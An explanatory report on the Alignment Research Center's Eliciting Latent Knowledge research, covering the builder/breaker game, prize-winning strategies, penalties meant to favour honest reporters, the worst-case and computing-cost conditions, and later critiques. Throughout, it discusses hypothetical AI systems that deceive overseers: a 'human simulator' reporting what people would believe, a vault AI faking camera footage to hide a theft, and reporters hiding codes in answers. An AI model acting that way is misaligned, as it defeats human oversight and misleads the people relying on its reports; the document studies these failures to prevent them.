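Sam Marks won a prize for a strategy based on the idea that a reporter's answers shouldn't change much when the world changes only a little. The Alignment Research Center published the strategy with a counterexample, and the two make up a complete round of the game.

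In one thought experiment, a robber puts up a screen in front of the vault's camera, showing a film of the room with the diamond in it. The camera catches the screen going up unless this happens between two frames, in which case the footage looks normal. The screen goes up in 1 second on the first attempt and in half the previous time on each later one, until the tenth is too fast for the camera. The robber gets the diamond every time, and someone asks each reporter whether the diamond is still in the room.

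| Attempt | Time the screen takes | Does the camera catch it? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | 0.5 seconds | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | 0.25 seconds | Yes | No | No |
| 9 | About 0.004 seconds | Yes | No | No |
| 10 | About 0.002 seconds | No | No | Yes |

The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event. The direct translator treats them alike, but the human simulator suddenly changes its answer. ARC says this happens because the simulator in effect runs a process backwards, working out the state of the world from what a person sees. Even when a function is continuous, so that small changes in the input make only small changes in the output, its inverse may not be.

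The builder's strategy in step 1 is to penalize such jumps. The obvious way to find situations that differ only slightly is to look for pairs in which the predictor's activations are close. Let z and z′ be the predictor's internal states in two such situations, and let R be the probability the reporter gives that the diamond is in the room. One version of the penalty is

λ × |R(z) − R(z′)|

where λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. To take invented numbers, suppose the direct translator gives 0.01 for both attempts. Its penalty is zero. A human simulator that goes from 0.01 to 0.99 gets a penalty of 0.98λ. The attraction is that nobody has to label the tenth attempt correctly, or even know that a theft took place.

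In step 2, the breaker supposes that the predictor stores what it knows as a set of sentences. Two sets that differ only by a "not" can describe very different worlds. In step 3, the builder still wants the direct translator, but with this predictor an honest reporter has to change its answer completely when a "not" appears, so its answers jump between nearly identical states. In step 4, the breaker points out that a human simulator can easily be closer to continuous, so the penalty favors the wrong reporter.

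The builder can still try to repair the strategy in step 5 by making the predictor learn a smoother representation, for example one in which the observations vary continuously with the internal state. ARC wasn't sure that such a representation exists in general. It also objected more directly that small changes in the world can have abrupt effects. For example, a slight change in a ball's momentum can determine whether it clears a ridge or rolls back, which changes where it is a few seconds later. An honest reporter has to report that difference, however smooth the representation is.

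ARC hadn't found a definition of continuity that avoids these problems, or one that makes the direct translator more continuous than the human simulator. This leaves the breaker ahead, but it doesn't prove that no such definition exists.

Marks's strategy won because none of the nine features on ARC's list concerned continuity. One of them allowed for undetectable tampering that has nothing recognizable in common with detectable tampering, and the screen example doesn't show how the strategy would handle such a case. But the penalty compares activations, and two situations could be close in the predictor's activations without looking alike to a person. To defeat the strategy, the breaker had to deny that small changes in the world appear as small changes in the predictor, which the screen story makes easy to assume.

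### What readers made of the method

One contest entrant who later reviewed the report wrote that most of its value had come from seeing the game in action, and thought the examples had helped others understand how ARC thinks. *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* (2023) applies the game beyond ELK by having readers alternate between a "builder step" and a "breaker step" on their own safety proposals. Its author knew of no other way to train big-picture intuitions about which solutions are promising. Young scientists usually get such intuitions from failed experiments. In this exercise, readers have to judge for themselves whether a proposal fails, using the same judgment the exercise is supposed to improve.

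Machine learning researchers had often told Christiano and his co-authors that theoretical work on alignment lacks good feedback and has too weak a connection to real risks. Christiano and colleagues share many of these concerns but think the game avoids the worst of them. If they can't make an idea precise, they treat this as a failure they can learn from. They also say they can trace every counterexample to a situation in which a powerful AI deliberately disempowers humanity.

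ARC's main practical argument for the game is speed, since it can test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement and test one. The contest supports this argument, because ARC published the results about three weeks after the deadline, which would have been impractical if it had needed to train a model for each entry. But speed is useful only if the tests on paper reject the right strategies, and the contest provides no evidence about that. ARC also argues that the game can address problems that are hard to study in experiments because current models are too weak, though this argument was stronger in 2021 than it is now.

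Abram Demski, whose notes on ELK Hudson had distilled, suggested changes to the game in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022). He considered the game more or less the ordinary method of philosophy, but found it helpful to see it written down. He preferred to treat it as cooperative, with both players wanting a plan that works. The builder tries not to miss good plans, while the breaker tries not to accept bad ones. A good breaker therefore looks for counterexamples that rule out as many similar proposals as possible. If the breaker can find only a fiddly technical objection, that's a good sign for the plan.

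Demski also warned that people mistake the breaker's statements for predictions. The breaker claims only that reward can't rule out AI systems learning to tamper with their own reward signals, but someone who reads a lot of alignment research might conclude that researchers are confident this will happen.

Demski thinks the game also works without the worst-case standard. The builder could argue that a plan will probably succeed, and could dismiss a counterexample as improbable after stating the assumption that makes it so. The breaker could reply that the assumption is doubtful, or that many similar counterexamples are easy to imagine and together are too likely to ignore. This version would draw out the builder's assumptions, whereas ARC's contest mostly recorded the breaker's.

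Other readers were more critical. Miss Aligned AI asked bluntly how trusting a reporter differs from trusting the AI. The game starts from the same doubt, since in every round the breaker tries to describe a reporter that nobody should trust. But the game can't show that building a reporter was a good idea.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who had also posted an ELK proposal, made a more damaging objection in the comments on Demski's post. He thought the game encourages people to keep assuming that speculative dangers are real until they are exploring only a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space". His example was a network that first learns by imitating data and then receives rewards for approaching a diamond. A breaker might say that the network could come to care about the reward process instead of diamonds, and a builder might then abandon simple reinforcement learning for something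 very complicated. Turner would rather ask which training conditions cause this failure. He thought researchers could learn a lot by looking inside such a network to see which concepts the rewards strengthen.

Demski replied that a builder is free to make this kind of argument. He wondered whether Turner was really describing a bad habit of treating counterexamples as conclusive and forgetting to return to dropped strategies. Turner agreed that he had been criticizing the game as he remembered people playing it, but said his main point was that experiments can resolve some of the uncertainty. Demski accepted that testing an assumption could be the builder's next move, but he was still wary of relying on such tests because he didn't see how to generalize confidently from today's systems to much more capable ones.

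Demski's reply works better for his own version of the game than for ARC's. If Turner's experiment showed that networks rarely come to care about the reward process, a builder playing by Demski's rules could use the result to dismiss the counterexample. Under ARC's rules, the breaker would still win the round because the failure would still be possible.

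## The worst-case standard and the limit on computing cost

Under ARC's worst-case standard, a single coherent case is enough to defeat a strategy, however unlikely that case is.

### One strategy for every predictor

Let S be a training strategy and c a case. A case settles how the predictor works inside, how the people who label the data think, and which reporter training finds when several fit the data equally well. The standard asks for this to be true:

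∃S ∀c: in case c, S yields a reporter that never gives an answer it clearly knows to be wrong

In words, a single strategy must work in every coherent case. Swapping the two symbols would require only that each case have some strategy that works in it, which is much easier to satisfy. Someone who knew exactly how a particular predictor represents diamonds could write its direct translator by hand. But developers have to choose a strategy without knowing which predictor they will get, and they may not be able to interpret that predictor afterwards.

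In the comments on ARC's contest announcement, one reader proposed starting with evaluators who are easy to fool, labelled H₁, H₂ and so on, with an ordinary human at H₁₀₀. The developers would punish the reporter whenever it told a weak evaluator something false that the evaluator would believe, then move on to a slightly stronger evaluator. The reader hoped that the reporter would learn never to deceive anyone. One of the 2021 report's authors replied that the reporter might extrapolate the series and imitate H₁₀₀ straight away. The reader asked how it could do that without ever seeing H₁₀₀'s judgments. The author answered that this ability might happen to be easier for training to find than honest translation, and suggested picturing training as drawing reporters from a giant barrel until one gets a perfect score. The author accepted that the scheme might produce an honest reporter in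 practice.

A strategy that works on 99% of the predictors that training is likely to produce does very well by an average-case standard but fails ARC's worst-case standard.

A high average is less reassuring when it is taken over the plans that a single reporter has to judge, so even someone who doesn't care about unlikely predictors has reason to care about rare mistakes. Suppose a reporter wrongly approves one plan in a million. It would look almost perfect on randomly chosen plans, but a search through a billion plans would come across about a thousand that it wrongly approves, and would choose one of them if its footage looked best.

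The worst case is bad because of how the predictor and reporter happened to develop in training, not because someone is attacking the system. A group discussing the SmartVault got stuck on the robber, who seemed to be an outside enemy. They suggested a story without an attacker, in which a SmartFabricator is supposed to arrange carbon atoms into diamonds but might make a fake or put a screen in front of the camera. The reply was that the two stories are basically the same, since the vault's AI could itself put up the screen to hide that it had let the diamond go.

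### Why ARC plans for the worst case

Christiano and colleagues mainly worry that a method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people might work until those systems reach human level and then break very quickly. If progress is fast, researchers may not have time to develop another method.

One objection is that the method may only need to work until weaker AI systems can help solve alignment. Some optimists expect developers to train only such systems at first, on tasks that break down into pieces people can understand. Christiano and colleagues answer that a worst-case solution would make survival more likely if AI advances quickly or people fail to coordinate. That is a good reason to want one, but it doesn't show that the optimists' plan would fail.

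Eliciting Latent Knowledge also raises the concern that clear warnings may not come until the danger is close, because the failures are hard to study in weaker systems. Replies on the contest page disagreed about how capable a model must be for the problem to apply. According to one, ELK only starts to apply once a model can talk about hypothetical situations. According to another, the spirit of the problem applies even to very tiny models, which would let researchers look for human simulators early. But an early success might not last. In the report's counterexample to penalising complexity, the direct translator is simpler than the human simulator when the predictor is small but more complicated once the predictor is large enough, so the penalty would work in a test on the small predictor.

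The last part of the argument is that a worst-case algorithm may be easier to find than one that works in practice, because simplified cases on paper are quick to study. And if any strategy can meet the standard, aiming for it rules out many other strategies.

But simplifying can discard something that would have helped. A footnote in the report gives a deliberately crude example. A method that works on Bayes nets with fewer than 10⁹ parameters might work on a realistic, messy AI with up to 10¹², because most of the messy AI's parameters don't describe one model of the world. That thousandfold margin would be very useful to a developer, but it makes no difference under the worst-case standard, because the method still fails at some larger size. Narrowing the search also helps only if some method can meet the standard.

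Even if all three premises are true, they justify asking only for methods that keep working as models grow. ARC goes further and asks for methods that work however large models become and whatever they learn, including things that no realistic training run would teach them.

### Whether a Bayes net is the worst case

Cotra gave the same defense for assuming that people reason with Bayes nets as she gave for the assumption about the predictor. She wrote that people don't really think like this, but a world where they did would be coherent, and alignment shouldn't fail there. She added that a messier picture of human thought didn't seem to make ELK any easier.

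A commenter asked whether this meant that the Bayes net wasn't the worst case. If a messier mind is at least as hard to handle, a strategy that works on Bayes nets could still fail on it.

Christiano didn't claim that assuming people reason with Bayes nets was the worst case. He was happy to use the assumption as long as it was easy to think about and ruled out every algorithm he and his colleagues could see. If an algorithm survived, he thought it very plausible that a new counterexample would turn up. He also thought that if ontology identification is impossible, it is most likely impossible for people who reason with Bayes nets too.

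This fits the standard above. Because S has to work for every c, one failure is enough to reject it, however simple the case. Success on a simple case shows only that S works in that case. The Bayes nets are therefore a good test for as long as every strategy fails on them, as was still true when the report came out.

### The unaligned benchmark

ARC's second condition is that a solution must be competitive. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues start from an "unaligned benchmark", the model that developers would train with a given architecture, loss function and optimization algorithm if they made no attempt at honesty. A solution to ELK modifies the architecture so that the model can also answer questions, and modifies how it is trained. The new training must use a similar amount of computation to the benchmark's. The finished model must run in about the same time as the benchmark and,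 when nobody asks it a question, do about as well at the original task.

If C is the cost of training the benchmark, the condition on training is roughly

cost of training the honest version ≤ (1 + ε) × C

where ε is small. The authors give no number for it.

ARC includes this condition because of competition from other developers. If making a system honest adds a lot to the computing cost, a developer who skips it can build a more capable system for the same money, and ARC doesn't want safety to depend on everyone agreeing not to. This premise about economics and politics is independent of the worst-case standard. One could ask for a method that works in every case, however much computing it needs, or for a method that needs little extra computing and usually works.

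### Three ways to enrich the data

The report's first three proposals after the baseline are attempts to produce training examples that the human simulator gets wrong. The limit on computation affects them in very different ways.

The first proposal has a human operator try to fool the people watching, and it depends on the operator knowing which trick to look for. Christiano and colleagues imagine that the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds that nobody has used them, and concludes that there was no tampering. The operator's label is correct, so a reporter that imitates the observer scores worse.

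The breaker replaces it with a reporter that imitates a much more careful observer who checks all hundred. A person could follow the operator's trick if the operator explained it, so this reporter can find it using only human concepts. The reporter infers as much as it can from the video and the actions, and in training it goes wrong only where the predictor has also missed the trick. The direct translator goes wrong there too, so no training example favours the direct translator. Later, the vault's AI uses a fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless to people. The careful observer misses this because no human net contains that fact. Spending more money would not fix the problem, because a thousand more operators would only produce more tricks that people can understand.

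The second proposal is to have AI assistants help people do science, which here covers everything from reading books to running experiments. Developers might train the assistants by debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, or by iterated amplification. The assistants could be dangerous themselves, but Eliciting Latent Knowledge assumes for the sake of argument that they do the science well and describe the results honestly. An operator who has learned about the transistors can now set up that attack and label it correctly, which catches the careful observer.

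In this counterexample, gradient descent discovers things that people doing science couldn't discover with similar resources. Eliciting Latent Knowledge compares a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second could easily take much more compute to train. If so, an amount of compute close to the benchmark's is enough to uncover only part of what the predictor knows. A reporter that reasons with the best net people can reach with that compute will answer every training question correctly, as far as anyone can tell, but will miss tampering that depends on the rest of the predictor's knowledge.

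If the budget is unlimited, this counterexample no longer applies, because the assistants can keep working until people have caught up. Christiano and colleagues give no other reason for rejecting the proposal.

The third, imitative generalization, is designed to stay within the computing limit. Its search for the best net can use as much computation as training the benchmark would have. It relies on a learned model of how a person with AI help would make predictions after each change to the human net. The method still fails if the best net has no node for a diamond.

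But nobody would need such a strange net if ordinary science could reach the same knowledge without too much computation. The builder turns to the third proposal because the second exceeds the computing limit, so in the report's argument that limit leads to the mismatch of concepts that takes up most of the remaining pages.

### Murphy's objection

Murphy (2022), in *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA*, noticed how much the report's case against debate and IDA depends on the second counterexample. (IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification, another name for iterated amplification.) Murphy had remembered the report as having fundamental objections to both techniques, but went back to look for them and found only the one about computation.

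Murphy also thinks this objection doesn't apply well to the SmartVault. The owner wants to keep a diamond, and it doesn't matter if someone else protects theirs sooner or for less money. Murphy illustrates this with a conversation at a yacht party. One guest bought the cheapest vault on the market and lost the diamond while the vault's mechanical arm held a photograph of the room in front of the camera. The guest had earlier told friends they were wasting money by paying five times as much for a vault based on debate. Murphy argues that a well-designed system would give the reporter as much computation as it needed, or would use debate to choose the vault's actions.

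Murphy's best guess was that the authors were thinking of the real world, where companies may be racing to build powerful AI, and hadn't adjusted the story to match. That seems right. In the story, the diamond's owner alone bears the loss if the cheap vault fails, whereas an AI developer who saves money on safety may also put everyone else at risk. The story therefore gives a reason to want an honest reporter, but no reason it has to be cheap.

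Murphy took the discovery as good news for debate and amplification. The contest comments, seven months earlier, are less encouraging. One reader asked whether ARC would consider ELK solved if the amount of computation didn't matter. The person who replied guessed that helping people to understand more still wouldn't work, or not without a lot of further work, but said that this was less obvious and "the counterexamples get weirder". Another reader asked for any strategy that would succeed if it didn't need far too much computation. The only one offered was to train the model to predict what people would predict, which gives up most of the predictor's usefulness. The person answering knew of no strategy that "merely" needed a huge amount of computation, and thought that finding one would be major progress.

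So the authors didn't believe that money alone would solve the problem. But they hadn't published a counterexample to show why, and Murphy was judging what they had published.

### What the extra cost may be spent on

Another exchange in the contest comments includes figures for the limit on computation. An entrant had suggested rewarding the predictor for using concepts that people can recognise when they examine its network. Under this proposal, a predictor with separate neurons for diamonds and robbers would score better than one whose neurons people couldn't interpret, and its concepts would always stay close to ours.

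One of the report's authors replied that this approach isn't competitive. The best predictor might be one that nobody can understand, and developers who insisted on familiar concepts would lose out to those who didn't. The approach might work in practice if the loss was small and developers agreed not to take the more dangerous one, but ARC wasn't looking for that kind of solution.

The entrant then asked why the same objection doesn't rule out everything else. Each of the report's penalties also pushes training away from the human simulator, which is quick and simple, and towards something slower. The entrant wanted to know why it is acceptable to do this to the reporter but not to the predictor.

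The answer was that the reporter takes little compute to train. If training the reporter takes 10 units of compute and training the predictor takes 100, a method that doubles the reporter's compute raises the total from 110 to 120, an increase of about 9%. Interfering with the predictor could require far more compute, because the concepts it loses may be the ones that make it efficient. So in practice, competitive proposals are mostly those that leave the predictor's training unchanged.

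This rule is much more definite than "only a small amount more computation", and an entrant who had read only the report could easily have missed it. It also depends on the 10% figure, which the person answering offered as a hope.

### When honest translation is itself expensive

Nobody had shown that an honest reporter could use so little computation, and ARC's own list of hard cases seemed to rule it out, because it includes cases where the correct translation can take an arbitrarily large amount of computation. In March 2022, Demski pointed out in a post on the computational complexity of ELK that this makes the problem intractable if taken literally. A builder would have to argue that translation can't take that much computation, or ARC would have to weaken its requirements.

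Demski thought the answer depends on what counts as the predictor's knowledge, and set out three levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, the predictor counts as knowing whatever anyone could infer from its internal state. If it knows how a row of dominoes is arranged, the reporter has to know how they will fall, even if the predictor never worked this out. That would be safe, since the reporter would leave nothing out, but there is no limit to what it might have to calculate.

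The middle level counts only what somebody could actually make use of. A person with a book about a fast sorting algorithm can use the algorithm, while a person with an encrypted copy of the book can't. Demski's provisional definition is about a program that reads a record of the predictor's calculations and reports on some fact, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The predictor has the knowledge if

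K + log T < L

where K is the length of the program, T is the time it takes to run and L is a limit chosen in advance. Because of the logarithm, a program can take a good deal longer to run without using up much of the limit. The program may also decline to answer in some situations, but whenever it does answer it has to be right. It has to cover situations in general, since otherwise knowledge would be far too easy to have. For any single situation, either the program that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" gives the right answer, and both are very short.

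This limits the computation needed to run a translation, but finding the translation might still take far too long. At the easiest level, the predictor also has to know that it has the knowledge. Demski hoped this could limit the computation needed for the search as well, because an AI can't deliberately deceive people about something unless it is aware that it could tell the truth. This level might give weaker safety guarantees, and Demski didn't yet know how to define it.

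Christiano replied that he had meant something less drastic. A translation can become as complex as you like while the predictor grows, but he didn't think it could become arbitrarily complex compared with the predictor. If knowledge means only what the predictor actually uses to do well at its task, there is some hope that

complexity of reporter ≤ complexity of predictor + h

where h depends only on the human's way of thinking. A later forum post argued that this holds only in a narrow version of the problem.

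Even if the inequality holds, it doesn't show that training the predictor and reporter together would be not much harder than training the predictor alone. Competitiveness requires this, and Christiano hoped it would be true. But the inequality would allow a reporter about as complex as the predictor. If training compute rises with complexity, the reporter could then need roughly as much compute as the predictor, instead of a tenth.

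Another commenter wondered whether a "solution" could be slow. People call an algorithm for inference in Bayes nets a solution even though the general problem is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm is fast on every net. That use of the word is reasonable, but the limit on computation excludes it. Christiano said that if someone found an impossible case, he would want to change the problem statement openly rather than quietly ask for success only where it is possible. He didn't know of any such case at the time.

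### If the standard is relaxed

A developer who can't get a guarantee will want to know which of the report's ideas are most likely to help. A commenter on an earlier draft asked this about the penalties, especially whether each was likely to work if the others failed.

Christiano didn't think the report's method was well equipped to answer most questions of this kind. Without the worst-case standard, he would rather reason in a much messier way, guided by experiments. The theoretical work would contribute a list of possible algorithms and difficulties. The game's results don't distinguish a strategy that fails in one strange case from one that fails in nearly every case, since both count as losses.

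His one practical suggestion was that, because reporters take relatively little computing, developers could train many of them by different methods and check whether any reports tampering. If each reporter took 10% of the computing used for the predictor, ten would take as much as the predictor. The idea works best if the methods fail for different reasons, and less well if the vault's AI is searching for plans that get past all the reporters.

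The alignment researcher Leo Gao considered the same question in a short, explicitly tentative post in March 2022. Gao saw two main ways ELK could still be solvable in practice even if it is impossible in general, each of which removes one of ARC's conditions.

One possibility is that the predictor's concepts are not very different from ours. A strategy then wouldn't have to handle cases in which translation is hopelessly complicated, because they wouldn't come up. There is some reason to expect this, since language models learn from human writing, which is full of human concepts. But Gao had become less optimistic about it. With unlimited computing power, the best way to predict the world would be something like simulating every molecule of air, so at some level of ability the concepts must become strange again. The hope is that they stay familiar up to the level at which models become dangerous.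 Gao warned against reading much into any experiments showing that concepts become more human as models grow, because the trend could reverse before models reach that level.

If science instead isn't much more expensive than gradient descent, the report's second proposal would be affordable. Gao thought this would remove most of the reason to work on ELK, because developers could get the same knowledge by doing more science. A reporter would only save them money, much as a model that predicts people's ratings saves asking a person every time. Gao wasn't very hopeful about the existing methods for this either, but held that view loosely.

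### What became of the forecasts

Christiano thought there was a 50% chance that the worst-case solution ARC was looking for didn't exist. He gave a 25% chance of major progress within a year, meaning progress that would change the authors' picture of the problem. His co-authors held different views. At the start of the report, he and his co-authors also say they are optimistic about an easier target, which is to make significant progress by the end of 2022 towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard.

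By December 2022 ARC had a new plan. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the plan into three challenges: defining what it means to explain a model's behaviour, finding specific enough explanations for the behaviour that matters, and checking whether a new instance happens for the same reason. ARC expected significant progress on the first and third within six months. It had no simple story about why finding the explanations should be feasible, and called this the natural candidate for the main technical risk.

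It is hard to say whether this fulfils the forecast, because Christiano hadn't specified what would count as a major change. ARC certainly saw the problem differently. It had neither solved the problem nor proved that no solution exists, so the 50% forecast remained unresolved.

David Matolcsi worked on the plan at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of it. In his series of posts *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi (2025) wrote that his former colleagues usually gave the ambitious version a 10–20% chance of success, and that his own estimate was much lower. His colleagues thought a 10–20% chance was enough to make the work worthwhile. Their figure isn't comparable to Christiano's 50%, because he was estimating the chance that a solution exists and they were estimating the chance that a particular plan succeeds.

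The plan Matolcsi describes keeps both of the 2021 conditions. ARC believes that every surprising mathematical statement has an explanation, and that in the right formal language the explanation is not much longer than the statement. The first belief allows no exceptions, like the worst-case standard, and the second limits the explanation's length, much as the other 2021 condition limits computation. A neural network is a mathematical object, so ARC hoped to find explanations of its behaviour while training it, using an amount of computation comparable to the training itself.

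Much of Matolcsi's doubt concerns how much computation the search for explanations would need. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon goes round the Earth, but doesn't know that gravity accounts for both. An explanation that connects them is better by most measures. But if the search is rewarded for finding it, the search may use up its computation rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never knew, before it reaches any deception. Matolcsi saw no limit to how much more computation this could take than the model itself. If the search isn't rewarded for going deeper, it may accept "the model behaves nicely when asked" as a plain fact about the training data and stop there. ARC usually answered that an explanation only has to cover as much as the model knows, but Matolcsi never understood how to put that into practice.

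Matolcsi still thought there was a decent chance that the research would produce some useful technique, even if the full plan failed. One ARC researcher replied that, in their personal opinion, the best case for the work was the intermediate goal of a formal theory of such explanations that was good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. Such a theory would fall well short of a solution to ELK.

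A researcher who had since returned to ARC answered again in 2026, saying the plan had become much more definite. ARC no longer expects to choose what to explain. For a network with a trillion parameters, it hopes to find a single explanation of about the same size that accounts for all the structure the network has learned, and to leave the unimportant details to ordinary calculation. The researcher agreed that this makes the plan look a lot more ambitious, but thought it would succeed or fail sooner. The researcher added that success would show people how to align systems built in the current way, but not necessarily the systems that those systems go on to build.

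## What the prize entries assumed about the predictor and the reporter

Many of the counterexamples in the 2021 report, and in the contest that followed it, assume that the human simulator is simpler than the direct translator once the predictor is large enough. The human simulator reproduces a person's reasoning, so its complexity depends on the size of that person's model of the world, while the direct translator has to find human concepts inside the predictor, so its complexity can grow with the predictor. With a large enough predictor, a training method that rewards simplicity will therefore select the human simulator.

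### Comparing the two reporters' costs

With a regularizer, training looks for the reporter R with the lowest value of

loss(R) + λ × cost(R)

where λ is again the weight of the penalty. The cost may be the length of the reporter's description, the time it takes to answer or some other property. With the perfect labels that Christiano and colleagues assume, both reporters have equal losses, so training prefers the cheaper one. Raising λ strengthens this preference but can't reverse it.

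Suppose, with invented numbers, that the human simulator takes 10⁹ steps to answer a question, however large the predictor is, and that the direct translator takes 10 steps for each node in the predictor's Bayes net.

| Nodes in the predictor | Direct translator | Human simulator | Cheaper reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10⁷ steps | 10⁹ steps | Direct translator, by a factor of 100 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁹ steps | 10⁹ steps | Neither |
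| 10¹³ | 10¹⁴ steps | 10⁹ steps | Human simulator, by a factor of 100,000 |

The figure of 10¹³ nodes comes from the report, where it represents a net so large that almost any answer might require looking at many nodes. This assumption matters because if a question about the diamond needed only 1,000 nodes in a net of any size, the translator would take 10,000 steps and always require less computation than the alternative. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) excluded this possibility in its list of hard cases for the contest, where each node in the human's net depends on a constant fraction of the predictor's nodes.

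The report's Game of Life appendix shows where the growth could come from. In its example, people see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects that move or flicker. To find an object, the direct translator has to compare every cell in the matching pattern, so its work grows in proportion to the pattern's size. The human simulator reasons about whole objects, and its work grows more slowly. This result depends partly on the assumption that people's observations become coarser as the objects become larger.

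The assumption that the human simulator needs a fixed amount of computation is easier to question. The simulator has to infer what happened from the footage, which can be hard, while the direct translator can reuse similar inferences that the predictor has already made. If a larger predictor also makes better inferences, the direct translator will answer more questions correctly, and the simulator will need more computation to match it. Suppose that with a predictor of 10¹³ nodes, the simulator needs 10¹⁶ steps instead of 10⁹. The direct translator, at 10¹⁴ steps, then needs 100 times fewer steps than the simulator.

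A reader asked whether reuse would make the direct translator simpler as well as faster. The reply was that reuse helps much less with simplicity. It can reduce complexity by at most the complexity of the human's model, which doesn't depend on the size of the predictor. It can save time by avoiding up to all the computation that inference in the human's model would take, and that amount increases as computers improve.

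### The report's five penalties

The complexity penalty assumes that the direct translator has a shorter description than the human simulator. The simulator has to include the whole human model and a way to do inference in it, while the translator only has to specify how the predictor represents each human concept. Christiano and colleagues also consider training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamonds are. This shortens the translator further, but the simulator still needs most of the human model.

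Even this doesn't limit the translator's length. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. A predictor that represents the room as rigid bodies is fairly close to the human's model, but one that uses molecules, atoms or fields is further away, and each extra layer can make the translation longer. The authors call the example unrealistic and note that the physical world has only finite complexity. They think other mismatches could have the same effect, and that the inner workings of existing networks may already be complicated enough to make the translation long.

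Reuse matters most for the penalty on computation time. To defeat this penalty, the breaker has to assume that the training questions don't require hard inference in the human's net. Some inferences are hard. Nobody can recover the text of a well-encrypted message just by looking at it, for example, but such a message doesn't help the builder if the predictor can't decode it either, because both reporters then fail.

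The builder needs questions that are hard to answer from the footage but easy from the predictor's state. There must also be no other way to speed up the human simulator that takes less computation. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out a clever dataset that meets these conditions, and wrote that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than the earlier ones.

The penalty on downstream variables counts all the computation the predictor did to produce the values the reporter reads. It also counts the reporter's own computation, since otherwise the reporter could read only the inputs and redo the predictor's work. Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen that rips long after the theft. An honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone. The human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed the rip, because that is what would reveal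 the theft to a person watching.

This advantage disappears if the predictor can compute what people will believe before it computes what is true. A thief might rig the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and steal the diamond only if the rigging succeeds. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can predict that nobody will notice a theft before it has computed whether there will be one. The fastest reporter searches for an argument that the diamond is safe or an argument that a person will think it is, and answers "yes" as soon as it finds either.

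Such a reporter still does some honest translation, because this is sometimes the quickest way to answer. The authors hoped to use imitative generalization to find the translation and the shortcuts separately, so that developers could keep the translation and discard the shortcuts. They thought it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that better penalties could force bad reporters to contain an honest translation in this way.

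The fourth penalty treats the direct translator as a dictionary for one particular predictor. It might detect a diamond by checking whether nodes 38 and 187 are equal, a test that would give nonsense on most other predictors. The human simulator needs only the footage, so it works with any predictor that represents footage in the same way. The penalty is roughly

log(number of predictors that the reporter works with)

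A reply in the contest comments explained this by counting bits. Suppose a predictor takes 1,000 bits to describe, and a reporter gives consistent answers with only 8 possible predictors. Given the reporter, it takes only 3 more bits to identify the right predictor, so knowing the reporter saves 997 bits. The builder hopes the direct translator saves more bits than the human simulator.

The simulator can cheat by checking a few features of the predictor before each answer and producing nonsense if they are wrong, so that it works with only one predictor. It has to store what that predictor should look like, which takes a lot of information if the predictor is complicated but little if it has a short description. The counterexample therefore needs a predictor that takes a lot of computation to run but has a short description, such as a simulation of many atoms that all obey the same few laws.

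Christiano and colleagues saw a difficulty with this, because a good predictor also has to describe the starting conditions, including the people in the room and their psychology. They doubted that this would make the penalty work, but considered the question open. A later forum post described a simpler way to get around the report's version of the penalty. The human simulator could store only the predictor's length, or a similar measure of its size, and output nonsense when given a smaller predictor.

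The last penalty is for inconsistencies across different inputs. In the report's example, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping a thief and a 1% chance of faking the footage, so the diamond appears safe about 2% of the time. Some action sequences repeatedly access one memory location, which can be the first step in corrupting the camera. The predictor accounts for this and puts the chance of tampering in those cases at 49%. People notice the memory access but not its significance, and leave their estimate at 1%.

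The diamond now appears safe about 50% of the time. When it does, the human simulator gives a successful defence and tampering equal probability, as a person would. Each has an overall probability of 25%. Two independent events with these probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time, but the human simulator almost never reports both together. The direct translator gives tampering a probability of 49% and a successful defence 1%, and in this example its answers about the two are independent. Penalizing the negative correlation would therefore count against the human simulator.

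To avoid the penalty, the simulator can adjust its answers to push the correlation the other way. But the direction of the adjustment depends on whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond will appear safe, and running the full predictor on many inputs to find out would be slow. The breaker supposes that an intermediate model, which might be twice the size of the human's net, can find most of these errors. The predictor is 10¹² times the size of the human's net.

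A reader asked why such a small improvement on the human's net would catch most of the errors the full predictor catches. The reply was that the most suspicious correlations probably arise where people's estimates are furthest off, and a slightly better model would likely detect them. This is a further assumption about where people make mistakes, and it doesn't follow from the comparison of computational requirements. Christiano and colleagues called their argument against the consistency penalty "very far from watertight", and thought some consistency check might well give the direct translator a large advantage in computation.

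### What the prize families took for granted

The table sets out six of the families that the Alignment Research Center described in its results. Sam Marks's continuity proposal formed a seventh.

| Strategy | Assumption | General case that defeats it | Winners listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the reporter useful to another AI | Answers carry only their meaning | The reporter uses its answers as a code | 16 |
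| Restrict which activations the reporter reads | Facts sit in predictable places | Facts move around, or beliefs take less reading than truth | 6 |
| Compress the predictor's state | The shortest code is honest | A shorter code describes what people would believe | 2 |
| Use the reporter to define causal interventions | Changes stay local | The reporter reads a tiny change as an instruction | 1 |
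| Train a sequence of reporters | Predictors improve without sudden new modes | A whole new way of predicting appears at once | 3 |
| Use the human model as a subroutine | Honesty is the best use of it | A false description gets more useful work done | Not listed |

The last column counts the people or teams that ARC listed under each strategy. Karnofsky appears under two of them.

Some entries that received honorable mentions explain why so many people tried to reward usefulness. When two situations produce identical footage, only the direct translator can tell them apart, so one could reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict or more sensitive to the predictor's state. But a reporter could earn this reward without revealing what happened, by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the footage.

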